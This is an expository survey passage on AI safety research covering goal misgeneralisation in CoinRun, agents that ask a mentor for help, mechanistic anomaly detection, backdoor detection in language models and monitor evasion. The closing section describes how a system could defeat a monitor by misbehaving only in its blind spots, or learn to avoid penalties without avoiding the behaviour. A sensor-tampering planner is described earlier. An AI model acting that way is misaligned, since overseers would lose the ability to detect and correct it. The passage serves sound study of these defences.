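Some failures involve no strange text. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system learns, and competently pursues, a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use. The standard demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses CoinRun, a video game where a character must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the trained agent runs past the coin to the right-hand wall.

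The training levels fit both goals equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter. If a vase appears there, the training data don't show whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut concludes that the robot should notice the unfamiliar situation and ask.

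Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in 1,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in random places. The first agent asked for help when a score passed a threshold. A mentor, which was a second agent trained on such levels, then chose the first agent's next move. The researchers compared scores at equal rates of asking.

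Five scores measured how uncertain the agent was about its next move, for instance by its highest softmax probability. All five improved the results, but the agent mostly asked once it had reached the wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, a neural-network anomaly detector, to score either the raw image the agent saw or the agent's representation of it. Both versions did better than the uncertainty scores. But asking at random moments did about as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than the uncertainty scores.

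To find out why, they trained two "skylines", programs that learned when to ask for help by training on the test levels. The first received the raw image, and it asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the agent's representation. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. The agent's representation apparently contained no information about the coin, since running right had always been enough during training. No detector that works from that representation could detect that the coin had moved.

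Plaut reports a larger comparison from 2026, in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The baseline asked at random at the start of a level. Two simple methods did best, one asking when the agent's highest probability is low and the other asking with a fixed small probability at every step. Elaborate detectors, including an ensemble and Deep SVDD, did no better than the baseline. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those OOD research usually studies.

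Trinh and colleagues had called the fixed-probability rule asking at random, and the two experiments gave consistent results for it. The rule works because an agent that fails to finish keeps playing. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, the probability that it has asked is 63% by step 100 and 99% by step 460. In effect, the agent asks for help when a task takes too long. As Plaut points out, this succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, the agent would often ask too late.

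It is uncertain how far results from these games apply to language models. Plaut knows of no demonstration of goal misgeneralisation outside video games. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as a "single weak positive" and calls the property poorly defined. The one positive study may have recorded random or inconsistent behaviour instead of a wrong goal.

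### When asking for help provably works

The CoinRun agents failed to recognise the moment to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what follows if an agent can recognise it. At each of $T$ steps the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what the mentor would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that the step causes no catastrophe, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of getting through safely. The agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the mentor, whose action on $x_t$ is $\pi(x_t)$:

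$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The per-step safety probabilities multiply, so this requirement is much stricter than the average-error requirement in PAC learning. An agent that is safe with probability 99.99% at every step stays safe for 10,000 steps only 37% of the time.

The agent needs some basis for guessing which inputs are safe without asking the mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the agent faces an input $x$ and copies what the mentor did on a similar input $x'$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

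Even so, an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose inputs are drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, independently of the other sections, and the wrong one carries a small risk of catastrophe that peaks in the middle of the section. With $L = 1$, that risk averages 0.0025%. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000, while the mentor is never at risk.

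The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that safety is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of finite VC dimension and the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that no region is much more probable than it would be under a uniform distribution. Their algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and usually follows one drawn from it. At random steps it consults the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answer. It also asks for help when no stored input within a set distance has the answer that the drawn policy would give, and then stores the new input with the mentor's answer. This is the same test as the detector for separated supports, with local generalisation in the role of the distance $\tau$. As $T$ grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent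 asks for help approach zero.

The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it means little if the mentor performs badly. The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help also falls slowly, roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ after $T$ steps with $n$ measurements per input, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one measurement, the share is 10% after a million steps. With ten measurements it is 72%, and reaching 10% would take $10^{42}$ steps.

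Plaut reports an extension to settings where an action permanently changes the agent's situation. The extension still requires perfect distances between situations, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In MOOD, for example, a conversation where a tool returns an error is nearly identical to one where the tool succeeds, so a distance that doesn't single out the error message would treat them as alike. Another theorem, from 2026, replaces the mentor with a safe fallback action. The agent acts only in situations close enough to its training data, and within that region it gradually learns where it should hold back. The theorem assumes that situations arrive at random and that rewards change gradually with distance.

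Language models can already do something similar if told to. In an experiment that Plaut summarises, researchers gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools and told them to quit whenever they could not rule out negative consequences. With this instruction, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The researchers did not compare it with a prompt that simply asks for caution, so the improvement in safety may not have come from the option to quit.

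Plaut accepts the objection that an agent with bad intentions would not ask for help, and presents the method as part of training an agent to be unsure of its objective, not as a way to catch an agent that already has the wrong one.

### Grouping outputs by the mechanism behind them

Detectors based on text, representations or distances all failed on cases where a bad output looks like a good one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which uses the model's internal mechanisms as the cells, grouping together outputs that the same mechanism produced. It flags an output if its mechanism was not active on trusted examples.

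The motivating case is an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what sensors will show. In training, the predicted camera pictures look good because things really are good. An action that feeds the cameras a convincing fake would also lead to good-looking pictures, but for a different reason. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC hopes that this difference shows inside the predictor, so that a detector could notice it even if nobody had listed "camera tampering" as a failure.

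The same post explains how the hope could fail, with an example from arithmetic. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by picking a random $a$ below $n$ and testing whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod{n},$$

that is, whether both sides leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of $a$, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its factors, all divide 560. A prime passes because it has no factors to cause trouble, and 561 passes because of a coincidence among its factors. These are different mechanisms with the same result. Someone who used the test to search for a prime with some rare property could easily end up with a Carmichael number, just as a planner that searches for good-looking pictures could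 end up with a fake.

Better tests can tell primes from composites like 561 that pass the Fermat test. One uses square roots of 1. If $n$ is prime, a number's square leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$ only if the number is equivalent to 1 or $-1$. But $2^{140}$ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and $67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$. Since 67 is not equivalent to 1 or $-1$, 561 must be composite. Mathematicians found such tests only in the 1970s, and the Fermat test doesn't indicate how to construct them. Training might likewise find a predictor without finding any way to separate its mechanisms.

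The post's author knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test for telling them apart, but put the chance that a sufficiently general theorem is true at about 20%. If it is false, then when no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, anomaly detection would fail, and so would methods that train a model to answer questions honestly or that inspect its internals. ARC's fallback ideas include making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task.

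A researcher at ARC has since described this line of work as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody there had turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and the group was first working on explaining why a trained model performs well at all. In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, the group's returning executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. ARC plans to explain a model's behaviour in training and use those explanations to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Using explanations to judge whether an output looks good for the right reasons has had little recent attention.

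### Experiments with planted mechanisms

Other groups have tried simpler versions of the idea on models with a known second mechanism. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one like "Bob". The detectors learned from easy questions with names like "Alice", then had to separate the two kinds of prompt on harder questions with new names.

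An earlier version of the task used only two names, so a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing from the prompt. Using 16 names of each kind made detection worse or no better on every dataset except one. The best detector reached an average AUROC of 93.6% on Mistral 7B but 79.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are for detectors that had also been given the unlabelled test questions, a form of wild data. On Llama, average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 80%, and many were close to chance. No detector worked on every model and task.

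Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't use representations. They make many copies of a model with slightly altered weights. For each copy, they record how badly it does on trusted examples and how far its output on the new input differs from the original model's. If the two measures rise and fall together across the copies, the new output probably depends on the same weights as the outputs on the trusted examples, and hence on the same mechanism. If the correlation is low, they flag the new output as anomalous.

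They tested this on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and a trigger sets off. For example, a checkerboard patch can make a classifier label any picture an aeroplane. On image models, the method averaged 0.93 out of 1 on a standard rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, its AUROC was at least 98% for every type of backdoor, including in models altered to hide the backdoor from detectors that use representations.

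This is the strongest result for the approach, but a planted backdoor is a favourable case. Keenan and colleagues attribute the success to the backdoor's reliance on weights that normal behaviour hardly uses, which it needs in order to leave that behaviour undisturbed. A failure that uses the same weights as normal behaviour might not stand out. For example, excessive flattery may come from the same mechanism as ordinary politeness.

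### When the monitored system influences which inputs fail

A detection rate is an average over some distribution of failures. The 39% for MOOD's withheld failures is the average if all seven are equally common. A system that could choose how to misbehave and knew the monitor's weak points would write insecure code, which the monitor catches 0.6% of the time. In general, a monitor that catches 99% of randomly drawn failures may catch none if every failure comes from the 1% it misses.

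A trained model may come to evade its monitor without anyone intending it. *Returning to ARC* describes how this could happen when developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect, since training may then produce models that avoid the penalty without avoiding the behaviour. Outside attackers can also cause a model to evade its monitor. Keenan and colleagues cite work in which adversaries crafted inputs that triggered harmful behaviour while keeping the model's representations normal, which defeats detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance.

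ARC's researcher argues that developers can safely use samples to learn what people ask a model, because nothing has shaped people's questions to fool the developers. Using samples to learn about the model itself is not safe, because training has heavily optimised its weights to look good to the developers, and quite possibly to fool them.

Learning theory shows that a learner's error rate can depend heavily on where its inputs come from. Suppose a safe limit lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and a learner must say whether each number is above or below it. With random numbers this is easy, because after 1,000 of them the examples nearest the limit on either side are typically about 0.002 apart, and a new number rarely falls between them. But an adversary who sees the learner's answers can present the midpoint of the remaining gap each time and say the learner's answer is wrong. The gap halves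 at every step but never closes, so some limit is always consistent with what the adversary has said, and the learner errs every time. This happens even though the rule is simple, since the set of possible limits has VC dimension 1.

For this reason, the theorem about asking for help requires either smooth inputs or a stricter condition than finite VC dimension. With smooth inputs, an adversary can still choose each input's distribution but cannot concentrate it on a narrow gap. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary picks every input exactly.
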